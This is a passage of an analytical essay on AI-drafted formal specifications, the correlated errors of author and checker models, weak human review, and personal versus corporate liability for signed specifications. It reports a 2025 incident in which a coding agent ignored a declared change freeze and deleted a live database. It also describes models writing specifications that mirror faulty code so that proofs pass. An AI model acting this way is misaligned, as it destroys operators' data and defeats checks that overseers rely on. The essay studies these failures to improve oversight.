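The most encouraging result comes from Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*. They removed the formal specifications from 110 small programs and had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 write new ones. For 106 of the programs, the new conditions were logically equivalent to those an expert had written. For the other four, the conditions matched the code but not the description. For example, the description of one program allowed it to return any position where a number occurred in a list. The code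 happened to return the earliest position, and the model's conditions required it to.

The models had working code and a set of tests to help them, and they could try again whenever the proof failed. Because the code was correct, a model that just described what the code did would usually have written a correct specification.

In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained two models to write formal specifications for programming puzzles from each puzzle's description, input limits and some test cases, without any code. Their system accepted a specification only if it passed the tests and satisfied several AI judges. Without knowing which model had written each specification or seeing the judges' output, two of the researchers then reviewed 100 accepted specifications and confirmed 90.

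All ten errors were in the conditions on valid inputs. The models described the right answer correctly every time but left out conditions such as the range a number had to lie in or the format of a time. These errors were mild, since each specification was still right for every input the puzzle allowed. Wang, Yuan and colleagues suggest that the acceptance process missed them because the AI judge that compared the specification with the puzzle treated input conditions as belonging to a separate part of the document, and only a few tests covered that part.

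Conditions on inputs belong to E, Jackson's term for the facts about the setting, and the hospital's specification fell short there too.

### Weak, wrong and misled specifications

Models write much worse specifications when the code they are given is faulty. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 1,403 programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. They gave three models each program and its contest problem, without saying whether the program worked. A faithful specification should make a faulty program fail verification. Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the faulty programs.

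They sorted the failures into types, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a function should return the numbers that two lists share, in order, with each number listed once. Someone writes:

```python
def common(a, b):
    return sorted(x for x in a if x in b)
```

For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but this function returns [1, 1]. A model might write any of the following specifications for the result, r:

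| Specification | Faulty answer [1, 1] | Right answer [1] | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| `all(x in a and x in b for x in r)` | accepts | accepts | weak |
| `r == sorted(x for x in a if x in b)` | accepts | rejects | misled |
| `r == sorted(x for x in a if x in b and r.count(x) == 1)` | rejects | rejects | wrong |
| `r == sorted(set(a) & set(b))` | rejects | accepts | faithful |

The weak specification requires only that every number returned be in both lists, so even an empty list would satisfy it. The misled one describes what the faulty code does. The wrong one catches the faulty code by accident, since it would also reject the right answer. (For these two lists, the only answer it accepts is an empty list.)

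A wrong specification at least raises an alarm that somebody may investigate, whereas a weak or misled one lets the fault through with a proof that the program is correct. By Wang, Chen and colleagues' counts, faults got through this way in about 7% of all attempts on faulty programs, with 111 misled specifications and 74 weak ones.

The overall success rate of a quarter probably understates how often models succeed in current use. Many of the failures were syntax errors, and between 32% and 45% of the specifications without them were faithful. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning and couldn't classify many of GPT-5.5's more elaborate attempts, some of which may have been sound.

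Misled specifications are a particular concern with coding agents, which may write the code first and can then use it as a guide to what the acceptance tests should require. Measuring success by the number of proofs makes this worse, because specifications that mirror the code are easier to prove. On correct programs, Wang, Chen and colleagues found that 23% of specifications passed verification when models were given only the code, compared with 18% when they were also given the requirement.

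Experts can mistake a weak specification for a strong one. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 wrote for a task much like the example above. It required every number in the result to appear in both lists and no number to appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an automated check later showed that an empty list satisfied it.

### When author and checker err together

The usual remedy for a fallible author is a checker. If the author gets 6% of clauses wrong and the checker misses 10% of errors, multiplying the two rates usually underestimates the share of clauses with an undetected error, here at 0.6%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) explains why by adapting an older model of how separately written programs fail.

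Some clauses are harder than others. For each clause, let b be the chance that the author gets it wrong and t the chance that the checker then misses the error. Provided that the two err independently on any given clause, the share of clauses with an undetected error is:

escape rate = E[b × t] = E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E[b] and E[t] are averages over all the clauses, so one might simply calculate E[b]E[t]. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when b and t tend to be high on the same clauses.

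A hypothetical specification has 1,000 clauses, 900 routine and 100 hard. On each routine clause, the author has a 1% chance of making an error and the checker has a 5% chance of missing it. On each hard clause, those chances rise to 50% and 60%.

- The author's average error rate, E[b], is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059.
- The checker's average miss rate, E[t], is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.105.
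- Multiplying these gives 0.0062, or about six undetected errors.
- The true rate is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.0305, or about 30 undetected errors.

About 3.0% of the clauses therefore contain an error that escapes, compared with 0.6% if the errors and misses were unrelated. The covariance accounts for the difference. Nearly all the escaped errors are in the hard clauses, so even checking the 900 routine clauses perfectly would prevent fewer than one escaped error on average. Halving the checker's miss rate on the hard clauses would prevent 15.

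An organisation could measure this as Ghanem proposes, by comparing how often a checker misses the author's own errors with how often it misses errors that someone else has planted. In the example, the checker would miss 52% of the author's errors but only about 10% of errors planted at random, a ratio of about five. A ratio of one would indicate independence. The ratio can fall below one if the checker is strongest where the author is weakest. For example, a night nurse might be unable to check the scoring arithmetic but know exactly how often sensors come loose.

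If one model both writes and checks the document, the true escape rate could be worse than the formula predicts. The model may carry the same misreading into the check, and then the two don't err independently even on a single clause. Buying the checker from another company may not solve this, because, as Ghanem notes, different companies train their models on much of the same public text. (Ghanem's broader claim, that AI systems which build, defend and test software will all fail together, is one he presents as a hypothesis.)

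Wang, Yuan and colleagues found shared errors of this kind in their own data. Their method states each condition on the answer twice, once in general logical terms and once in a form that a computer can run, and proves that the two agree. One of the researchers reviewed 300 of the resulting puzzles by hand. The review and the proofs together revealed 14 specification errors, nine of which had passed the proof because both versions contained the same mistake.

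The proofs also revealed two errors that the human reviewer had missed. In one, the software grouped the parts of a formula differently from how a person would read it, so a condition that looked right rejected every possible answer. The reviewer and the proofs missed different errors, so it was useful to have both.

### One circle, 48 programs

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 people wrote programs from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*.

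The researchers gave five coding agents, running 23 models between them, the original specification for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each combination wrote the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an initial screen of 200 tests, and the researchers ran those 48 on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Programs written in different languages by different companies' models often failed on exactly the same inputs.

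The main shared mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a straight line, that circle is very large, even though a much smaller one would contain them. The clause was unambiguous but hard, and the models got it wrong in the same way.

Ambiguity explains fewer of the errors than Ron and colleagues suggest in their introduction, where they trace most of them to weaknesses in the specification. In their detailed analysis, it accounts for failures on two of the 15 conditions, where the specification didn't say how to compare nearly equal angles. They attribute most of the other failures to ordinary programming errors, so clearer wording would not have prevented the circle mistake.

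Ron and colleagues also combined programs in threes and took a majority vote, which cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Some of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program that accounted for more than half of all failures. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs, because a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs make.

The experiment tested builders working from a specification that a person had written. But a model that turns meeting notes into a specification and a second model that checks the draft against those notes are also reading the same text, and some of its passages are hard. There is direct evidence that voting can fail for specifications too. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model wrote 30 specifications for the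 same small task. Eight of them shared one mistake and only five were correct, so a vote would have chosen the mistake.

### Would the person signing notice?

Engineering boards hold engineers responsible for the AI drafts they seal, and coding tool suppliers make customers responsible for checking the output. Ghanem also wants a person or organisation to keep authority over the specification, since testing the code can't reveal that the specification itself permits a harm. As he acknowledges, this settles who is entitled to decide, but it doesn't make them good at finding mistakes.

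For *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Brun and colleagues (2026) gave 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, ten short functions each. Every function came with a plain-language description and an AI-written assertion about its result, and the programmers had to decide whether the assertion was right.

Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about four out of five in both cases. They took 97 seconds on average to wrongly accept an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds to catch one. Neither general programming experience nor experience writing assertions made a detectable difference.

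The gap was widest for the function that finds the numbers two lists share. The incorrect assertion was essentially the one marked "wrong" in the table above, and only 10% of the programmers who saw it objected. Of those who saw the correct assertion, 92% approved it. Even the correct assertion would have accepted an empty list, because in the experiment an assertion counted as correct if it never rejected a right answer.

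Suppose a reviewer with these success rates reads a draft of 100 clauses, ten of which are wrong. The reviewer will catch about five of the errors, miss the other five, and object to about 23 clauses that are fine. Only about one objection in six would be justified, and the author may soon stop taking them seriously.

The plain-language comments that an AI wrote for some of the assertions made no overall difference to accuracy, although Kaufman and colleagues had expected them to help. Programmers who read a comment that left out part of what the assertion required were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for those who saw no comment, but the only statistically significant difference was between incomplete comments and exact ones. The incomplete comments also made people more confident. This is worrying for a manager who reads the model's summary of a specification instead of the specification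 itself.

These rates don't transfer directly to people who sign specifications. The functions were only a few lines long, and the assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Current models would make fewer mistakes, though perhaps subtler ones. The participants received a $12 gift card and had nothing to lose by being wrong. In one respect their task was easier than the hospital manager's, because they could see the code and the experimenters had told them to assume it was correct. The lack of any link between confidence and accuracy seems more likely to carry over than the exact percentages. If it does, a signer's sense of having understood a document isn't good evidence that they have.

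Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other programmers to think aloud. They did best when they could compare an assertion with the description piece by piece, and one quickly noticed that an assertion was "entirely missing the integer criterion". This method reveals parts of the description that are missing from the draft, but a reviewer who compared the hospital's draft with the notes from the ward would have found that they matched.

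### Ritual review

A ritual review produces a signature but no independent judgement. QinetiQ performed one when it signed off BAE Systems' work on the Nimrod without reading the reports. AI drafting makes ritual review more likely, even among conscientious people.

One reason is volume. The programmers in the experiment spent just over two minutes on each question. At that pace, a specification with 500 clauses would take more than 18 hours to read, and a model can produce a new version in minutes. A manager with a Friday deadline and a dozen other duties must either delay the project or skim.

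The other reason is that the drafts are usually good. Ghanem draws on research into automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. It affects experts as well as novices, and training does little to prevent it. A reviewer who has read 200 clauses without finding a mistake is unlikely to read the next one with much suspicion. Better models will make this worse by first eliminating the easy errors that keep reviewers alert.

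In the formula, a purely ritual review sets t to one for every clause. All 59 of the author's errors in the invented specification would then escape, about twice as many as with a real check, though the paperwork would look the same.

### What helps

It is easier for people to answer a specific question about a specification than to keep reading it more carefully, and the best evidence on how to help them involves concrete examples. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, has a model write several versions of a program, finds inputs on which the versions disagree, and prompts the user for the right answer. For a function that finds shared elements, the user might have to decide whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who says no has settled that the result shouldn't contain repeats, without reading any logic. In a study with 15 professional developers, the proportion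 of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%.

That is a large improvement, but the study was small and run by the system's own developers. The method also has the problem of correlated error, because it generates a question only where the versions differ. If every version of the hospital's software treated a blank reading as normal, the method would not generate a question about blank readings.

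Negative tests check that a specification rejects what it should reject. For the program that searched a list, Faria and colleagues had a test claiming that the answer must be the earliest position. The test should fail because the program's description doesn't require this. If the software can prove the claim, the specification is too strict. When the researchers used this method on the four specifications that differed from the experts', Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four. But the researchers had already found those four by hand, so the result doesn't show how many faults negative tests would have found on their own.

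A computer can also produce negative tests in bulk by altering correct answers and checking whether the specification still accepts them. A related automated check exposed the weakness in the specification that experts had called strong. Lahiri cautions that the alterations need to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make. A test that forbids a normal score for a patient with no oxygen reading for ten minutes would have exposed the hospital's error, but a program that only alters scores would never have produced that test.

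Dai and colleagues try to break the correlation itself. For each task, their system constructs two small artificial languages, designed so that swapping words is not enough to translate a formula from one to the other. A model writes the specification separately in each language, and the system accepts the result only if it can prove the two versions mean the same thing.

This made the accepted specifications more reliable. On a set of harder problems, 50% of the accepted specifications written by GPT-5.4 mini passed all the researchers' checks, compared with 28% when the system chose by vote. Across the models and problem sets, the figure ranged from 50% to 81%, so many accepted specifications were still wrong. The method also accepted a specification for only about 30% of the easier problems and 9% of the harder ones, compared with 73% and 49% for voting. These low acceptance rates are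 less of a drawback than they seem, because the models' first attempts had included a correct specification for only 39% and 13% of the tasks, so voting must have approved many wrong ones.

Using two languages only partly reduced the shared errors. When both specifications in a pair were wrong, they agreed 22% of the time on the easier problems, down from 25% with a single language, and 6% of the time on the harder ones, down from 10%. The disagreements may be as useful as the agreements. One task was to check whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, appeared inside another, but the description didn't cover what to do if the word being looked for was empty. Most of the specifications in one language made the answer yes for that case, and most of those in the other made it no. The disagreement revealed that the task's author had left that case undecided.

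The easiest remedy is to have people write down their own view before they see the draft. Ghanem cites research by Buçinca and colleagues, which wasn't about specifications but found that people over-relied on a machine's answer less often when they had to commit to a judgement first. In the closest test with models, Wang, Chen and colleagues had models work out the conditions from the requirement alone before showing them the faulty code. The number of faithful specifications barely changed, from 676 to 680 out of 2,709. However, the models did see the code before writing the final version, and may have followed it.

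There is therefore less evidence for judging first than for concrete examples. But judging first is one of the few methods that can add information missing from both the notes and the draft. Before showing two night nurses anything, the hospital could have asked them to list the ways an alert might fail to sound. This would have taken less than an hour, and the nurses would probably have put a loose sensor near the top of the list.

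## Should a named person answer, or the company?

Asking two nurses for that list would have taken the hospital almost no effort, but nobody there had much reason to do it. The manager risked little by signing, and the supplier would pay only if someone sued and won. One remedy is to name a person who answers for the specification and has something to lose if it is wrong. Another is to make the company pay for the harm and let it decide whom to put in charge. Many established regimes do both. But there is little evidence that naming people makes them more careful, and naming the wrong person can be worse than naming nobody.

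### The argument for a name

The argument has three premises:

1. Somebody must have authority over the specification, including the authority to refuse it. Otherwise, people who notice a fault can't get it fixed.
2. People take more care over a decision if they expect to answer for it personally.
3. A company that names nobody can divide the work until everyone reasonably expects someone else to act.

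If all three are true, a company should give one person authority over each specification and make that person answer for it.

The premise about authority is hard to dispute. Jack Gillum complained that he had no authority over the Hyatt's steel fabricator, and Britain's military duty holders have authority because they can ground an aircraft. But a company could give someone this authority without penalizing them for misusing it. The premise about divided work describes the Nimrod safety case well, although naming an owner can also encourage everyone else to stop looking for problems.

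The case for personal consequences therefore depends mostly on the second premise, which is a claim about how people behave. Disciplining licensed engineers doesn't settle whether that claim is true, because nobody has isolated the effect of discipline on safety. Finance has tried personal consequences twice on a large scale.

### Chief executives and their accounts

After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies already had to file accurate reports, but the Act also required the chief executive and chief financial officer to become personally involved in how the company gathers the information, according to the law firm Carter Ledyard (2020). Under section 302, both must certify each periodic report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Section 906 requires a further statement that the financial report "fairly presents,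 in all material respects" the company's condition (Walpin, *Memorandum Concerning Criminal Penalties of Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Statute*). Like the hospital manager, these executives sign a document that other people mostly wrote.

The penalties look severe. The SEC can act against an executive who certifies a false report through negligence alone. Knowingly making a false section 906 statement is a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison if the act is also wilful.

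The SEC has seldom used its power to act against executives over false certifications. *Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) found that enforcement against the chief executives and finance chiefs of S&P 500 companies is "nearly nonexistent". According to their summary of the study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025), the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions alleging a false certification from 2020 to 2024, compared with 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2023 fiscal year alone. Nearly all the certification claims were added to a fraud case, and most targets ran small companies. In more than 20 years, the SEC has apparently brought only one case solely over a knowingly false certification, and none solely over a negligent one.

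Criminal charges have also been hard to prove. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former head of the healthcare company HealthSouth, of every charge, including false certification. One observer quoted in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* thought the government had wrongly assumed the case was a "slam-dunk".

Steinberg and Steinberg conclude that the certification requirement has failed. Their figures don't quite prove it, because they count enforcement actions and don't measure whether accounts became more honest. A threat that worked perfectly would also lead to few enforcement actions. But an executive at a large company who knew these figures would have little reason to fear the SEC over a careless signature.

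Compliance may even protect executives. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore studied companies that had to correct their published accounts. They theorise that complying with the Act's strictest rules on internal controls makes a company look well run, which reduces the pressure to hold its senior executives to account. Exempt companies have to prove themselves in some other way, such as replacing the chief executive. If that is right, a sign-off procedure for AI specifications could similarly shield the people who run it.

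In May 2026 the SEC proposed relaxing the outside check on those controls. About 81% of public companies would not need an auditor's opinion on them, though some are exempt already, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Registered Offering Framework and Public Company Reporting Requirements* (2026). Executives would still have to certify the reports, according to Frazier & Deeter's *SOX 404(b) Changes*. In a letter to the SEC, the law professor George Georgiev objects that the plan would exempt most public companies from much of a regime that Congress designed for them (Georgiev (2026)). The SEC had not yet approved the proposal in late September (Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*).

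### Senior managers in British finance

Britain introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, after the financial crisis had damaged confidence in regulators. A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management role, and a written statement sets out what that person is responsible for. A regulator can fine or ban a senior manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their own area. For less senior staff who could still do significant harm, the firm itself must certify every year that they are fit for the job. (This certificate concerns the person, whereas the American one concerns the accounts.)

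Penalties for individuals seem to have been rare here too, but one of the few concerned software. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not get into their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that TSB obtained enough assurance that its supplier was ready to run the system. This is very close to holding an individual accountable for an acceptance criterion.

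HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports what 58 respondents, many of them regulated firms, thought of the regime. A large majority wanted to remove the annual certificate from the statute. Large firms said they carried out thousands of assessments a year, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. A small minority thought it reinforced a sense of personal accountability among less senior staff. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) summarises the industry's view of the whole regime as broadly effective but unnecessarily burdensome. Firms have an interest in lighter rules, so their praise is stronger evidence than their complaint, but it is still only an opinion.

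The government and the regulators want to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability. Most of the regulators' first changes took effect in April 2026, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026). The larger changes need legislation, which the government announced in May (Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6*, 2026). The government plans to remove the annual certificate from the statute, require prior approval for fewer senior roles, and let regulators decide what the statements of responsibilities must contain.

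The second premise is plausible but unproven. Both schemes arrived with other reforms after a crisis, so nobody can say how the same executives would have behaved without the schemes. The British experience suggests that giving a few senior people defined responsibilities is more useful than certifying thousands of staff. If an AI company made every engineer sign for every prompt, the signatures would probably become a formality too.

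### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over goes wrong. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but the moral crumple zone Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* protects the technology at the expense of its nearest human operator.

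One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Under the certification rules Elish cites, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. People are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency, especially when automation has left them out of practice. If the pilot fails, the autopilot has still met its acceptance criterion, so an investigator who relies on it will find only human error.

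Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. In that case, the manufacturer was blamed. The harm emerged slowly, the technicians could not have known anything was wrong, and the machine had failed to perform as designed. In the Air France crash, by contrast, the automation did what its designers intended after a mechanical failure. If this contrast holds more widely, operators are most likely to be blamed unfairly when the system meets its specification, because there is no malfunction to blame instead.

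Elish is writing about public blame, not legal liability, but expects the one to influence the other.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design of Uber's software "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

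The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it switched, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. It identified the danger with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. It had also designed the software not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a collision, even though a slower impact might be less deadly. Volvo's own emergency braking was off, as it always was when Uber's software was driving.

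The software reported no faults during the trip. The failure was a specification error, since engineers who followed the design would have built the same car. The error was also foreseeable, because people often cross roads away from crossings, and the central reservation beside the crash site had a brick feature that looked like a path. Uber later ran the recorded data through revised software and reported that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

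The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as safety driver Rafaela Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers as contributing causes. Uber had removed the second employee who used to ride in each car, and it rarely checked the footage from the camera on the driver.

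In March 2019 a county prosecutor decided that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Jones Day (2019) notes that the prosecutor's letter did not explain why. *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (Wamsley, 2019) reports that the decision left open charges against Uber's managers or employees. However, Vasquez, the backup driver, was the only person prosecuted. She was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and was sentenced to three years' supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court, "The defendant had one job and one job only" (*Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, NHPR, 2023). Herzberg's family had settled with Uber soon after the crash.

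Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. Phone records show that she was streaming a television programme, although her lawyers said that she was looking at a work messaging app. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so she had some control that she did not use. But the NTSB also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber had done too little to prevent. Nobody went to court over the decision to design the system without accounting for people who cross the road away from a crossing.

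The case is a strong argument against holding the person nearest the machine accountable, but not against naming someone more senior. A named owner of Uber's specification for pedestrians would have had a reason to ask about people crossing mid-block, and prosecutors would have had someone else to consider. The danger is that a company will pick an owner who can't refuse. The Nimrod project team put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case, and an AI company could do the same with a specification, so that a junior employee in the office takes the blame instead of the person in the driving seat.

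### What a signer can pay, and what a signer may do

Individuals can't afford to compensate people for large harms. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, about 600 times what Abarca paid. Even a wealthy executive could not have paid for the €26.25 million repairs to the foundations at the Robin Rigg wind farm. If the law relied on individuals alone, most victims of a serious failure would get very little.

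Personal exposure may also make people defensive. A specification owner might demand tests that look good in an inquiry and skip a useful test that could produce awkward results. A rule that punishes only knowing falsehoods makes this worse, because people can avoid punishment by not asking questions. Section 302 covers negligence and ought to correct that, but the SEC has never brought a case on negligence alone.

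Some people will refuse to sign, which is often the purpose of the scheme. The Hyatt's owner and architect would have learned a lot if Gillum had refused to seal the drawings. Refusal does harm when the signer bears all the blame for a bad release and gets no credit for a good one. A hospital could then go without software that would save patients because no clinician wants to put their name on it. Careful people might also avoid the job and leave it to people who worry less.

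### Making the company pay

Company liability avoids much of this. An injured patient doesn't have to find out who wrote the clause about missing readings, and the company usually has more money than any employee. It can also change the deadlines, staffing and incentives that produced the clause. In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise companies would have a reason to replace human staff with AI to escape responsibility for mistakes. Schneier cites a German court that held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. Suppliers of coding tools rely on a similar defence in their terms, though a business that accepted those terms is in a weaker position than a member of the public.

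Lawmakers can make this liability depend on fault or make it strict. Under a fault rule, a court has to decide what a reasonable company would have specified, and following industry practice is not always enough. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio. Few tugs carried one, but the court found a breach of duty because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary AI standards may already carry some legal weight. Still, it is harder to judge whether an AI specification was adequate than whether a tug should have had a radio, and hindsight can make a missing clause seem like an obvious omission.

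Strict liability spares the court that judgement. It also gives the company a reason to look for dangers that no court would have blamed it for missing. But the company then pays for harms that nobody could have foreseen, which may discourage useful products.

Neither rule works well if the company can't pay. Suppose a software firm has assets of £10 million, and a flaw in its specification has a 1% chance of causing £200 million of harm. Removing the flaw would cost £1 million, which is less than the expected harm of £2 million, so the firm should do it. But the firm can lose at most £10 million, so its own expected loss is only £100,000, and it saves money by leaving the flaw in.

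Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer covering the full £200 million would have to charge about £2 million if the flaw remained and almost nothing if it were fixed, so the firm would gain by paying for the repair. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the flaw is there, which requires understanding both the specification and the ward.

Some harms are too large to insure. The United States caps the liability of nuclear operators at the most insurance the industry can obtain. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but doesn't limit the damage an accident could do. They think AI could also cause more harm than any industry could pay for, in which case the threat of a lawsuit gives far too little reason to be careful.

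Courts are slow as well. The steel at Robin Rigg began to slip in 2010, and the UK Supreme Court decided who should pay in 2017. By the time a court ruled on an AI specification, the developer might have replaced the model several times and the people who wrote the specification might have left. It would then be hard to prove that the specification caused the harm. The patient's lawyer could easily show that the hospital's scoring program ignored a blank reading, because the program does the same thing every time. A general-purpose model may respond differently to the same instruction, so a claimant might need costly experiments on a model that only the developer still has.

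### How existing regimes combine the two

| Regime | Who answers personally | What the organisation faces |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed engineering in Missouri | The engineer who seals the plans, who can lose the licence | Loss of the firm's authority to practise, and claims for damages |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | The chief executive and chief financial officer, who risk civil penalties or prison | SEC enforcement and claims by investors |
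| Senior Managers regime | Each senior manager, for a defined area, who risks a fine or a ban | Fines, and compensation for customers |
| British offshore safety cases | No individual owner of the case | No permission to operate without an accepted case, and prosecution for ignoring it |
| British self-driving cars | Not the person in the driving seat, whom the law protects while the car drives itself | No authorisation unless the company satisfies the authorities, and responsibility for how the car drives |

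None of these regimes relies on an individual to compensate the victims. Where they name someone, that person can lose money, a career or their liberty, and the organisation remains liable too. The person named also has the seniority or professional standing to say no, an authority the driver in Tempe did not have over the design of the car.

The offshore and self-driving regimes work without a named owner partly because the company needs approval before it starts, which gives an outsider a chance to ask what the company left out. The AI liability bills now before Congress also put the burden on companies, but an American developer can release a general-purpose model without anyone's approval. If the law named only the company, the first outsider entitled to demand an explanation might be a judge, years after the harm.

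## What would a workable scheme look like?

A judge asks about missing readings only after a patient has been hurt, so a workable scheme has to make somebody ask before the software reaches the ward. Requiring a signature can do that, but only under certain conditions, most of which the hospital manager's signature didn't meet.

### When a signature means something

The failures at the Hyatt, on the Nimrod and in the invented hospital suggest six conditions:

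1. The document is stable, so that everyone knows which version the signer accepted.
2. The signer meets a standard of competence and has something agreed to check the document against.
3. The signer can refuse, and a refusal stops the work.
4. The signer has the time and information to check.
5. The signer records reasons that somebody else can later judge.
6. A forum can demand those reasons and impose consequences.

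| Condition | Engineering seal | Safety case | AI specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable document | Met: the engineer seals particular drawings | Mostly met: owners revise the case, so they must review it again | Met for a document that a coding agent builds from, but not for prompts that staff edit daily |
| Competence | Met: a licence, plus a building code to check against | Partly met: clinical safety officers need training, but a military duty holder may know little about the design | Not met: no licence and no equivalent of a building code |
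| Authority to refuse | Met | Met where the owner can halt use, as when a duty holder grounds an aircraft | Depends on the company |
| Time and information | Partly met: the Hyatt's engineers could have checked and didn't | Partly met: nobody read the Nimrod reports properly | Rarely met: models draft faster than people read, and deployers can't see how developers trained a model |
| Record of reasons | Partly met: practice varies | Met: the argument is the record | Rarely met: many tools record only that someone approved |
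| Forum | Met: a licensing board can act before anyone is hurt | Met offshore, weaker in England's health service | Mostly courts, after the harm |

The gap in records is the easiest to close, because a company can start keeping them tomorrow, while the gap in competence is harder. Nguyen and Nguyen propose judging a specification by whether it is complete, consistent, unambiguous and testable, which would give a signer criteria to check. But the hospital's specification arguably met the last three criteria and failed only on completeness, which nobody can judge from the document alone.

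England's health service has trained thousands of clinical safety officers but still lacks a strong forum. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports on 11 focus groups held in 2025, all of which wanted to keep the standards mandatory. However, they found enforcement insufficient and asked for clearer consequences. Health bodies currently only have to "have regard" to these standards. Parliament has created powers to make compliance a duty and extend that duty to IT suppliers, and NHS England will probably use them when it revises the standards.

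### Where signing works now

The gaps in the last column matter less for a bounded system, meaning one with a known use in a known setting, such as the hospital's alert software or a payroll program. The people ordering such a system can freeze a version, choose a signer who knows the setting, and give that person time and the power to say no. They can't create a licensing board, but they can write a contract that lets the customer demand the supplier's reasons and withhold payment.

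An open-ended agent is harder to specify, because no document lists everything it will do. Its owner can still sign a limit on the actions it may take without approval, which Ghanem calls an action envelope. An accountable person sets the envelope in advance, and it includes only actions that people can undo in time. He cites a 2025 incident in which a coding agent ignored a declared freeze on changes and deleted a live database. The freeze did not protect the data, but the company was able to restore it from a snapshot. It then separated the agent's workspace from live data.

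Ghanem would let an agent write and run attack code on its own only against an isolated copy of the target, with outgoing network access blocked and someone able to stop the agent. OpenAI had meant to isolate many of its agents before the Hugging Face break-in. Signing off on such limits is therefore worthwhile only if the signer has seen evidence that they work.

Where staff change prompts daily, nobody will read every edit carefully. An organisation could instead sign a rule about which edits require retesting, such as any that alter a threshold, remove a safety instruction or extend the system to new people. The Australian Government's *Accountability*, guidance for public agencies, asks them to consider what acceptance tests to apply when the use of an AI system changes, and what records they will keep of a decision-maker's reasoning.

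General-purpose models are the furthest from meeting the conditions. A developer can sign for a narrow claim, such as how much help a model gives with a chemical weapon, but not for every setting in which people might use the model. A hospital that restricts the model to one task can sign for that task if the developer tells it enough about the model.

### Must people keep the final say?

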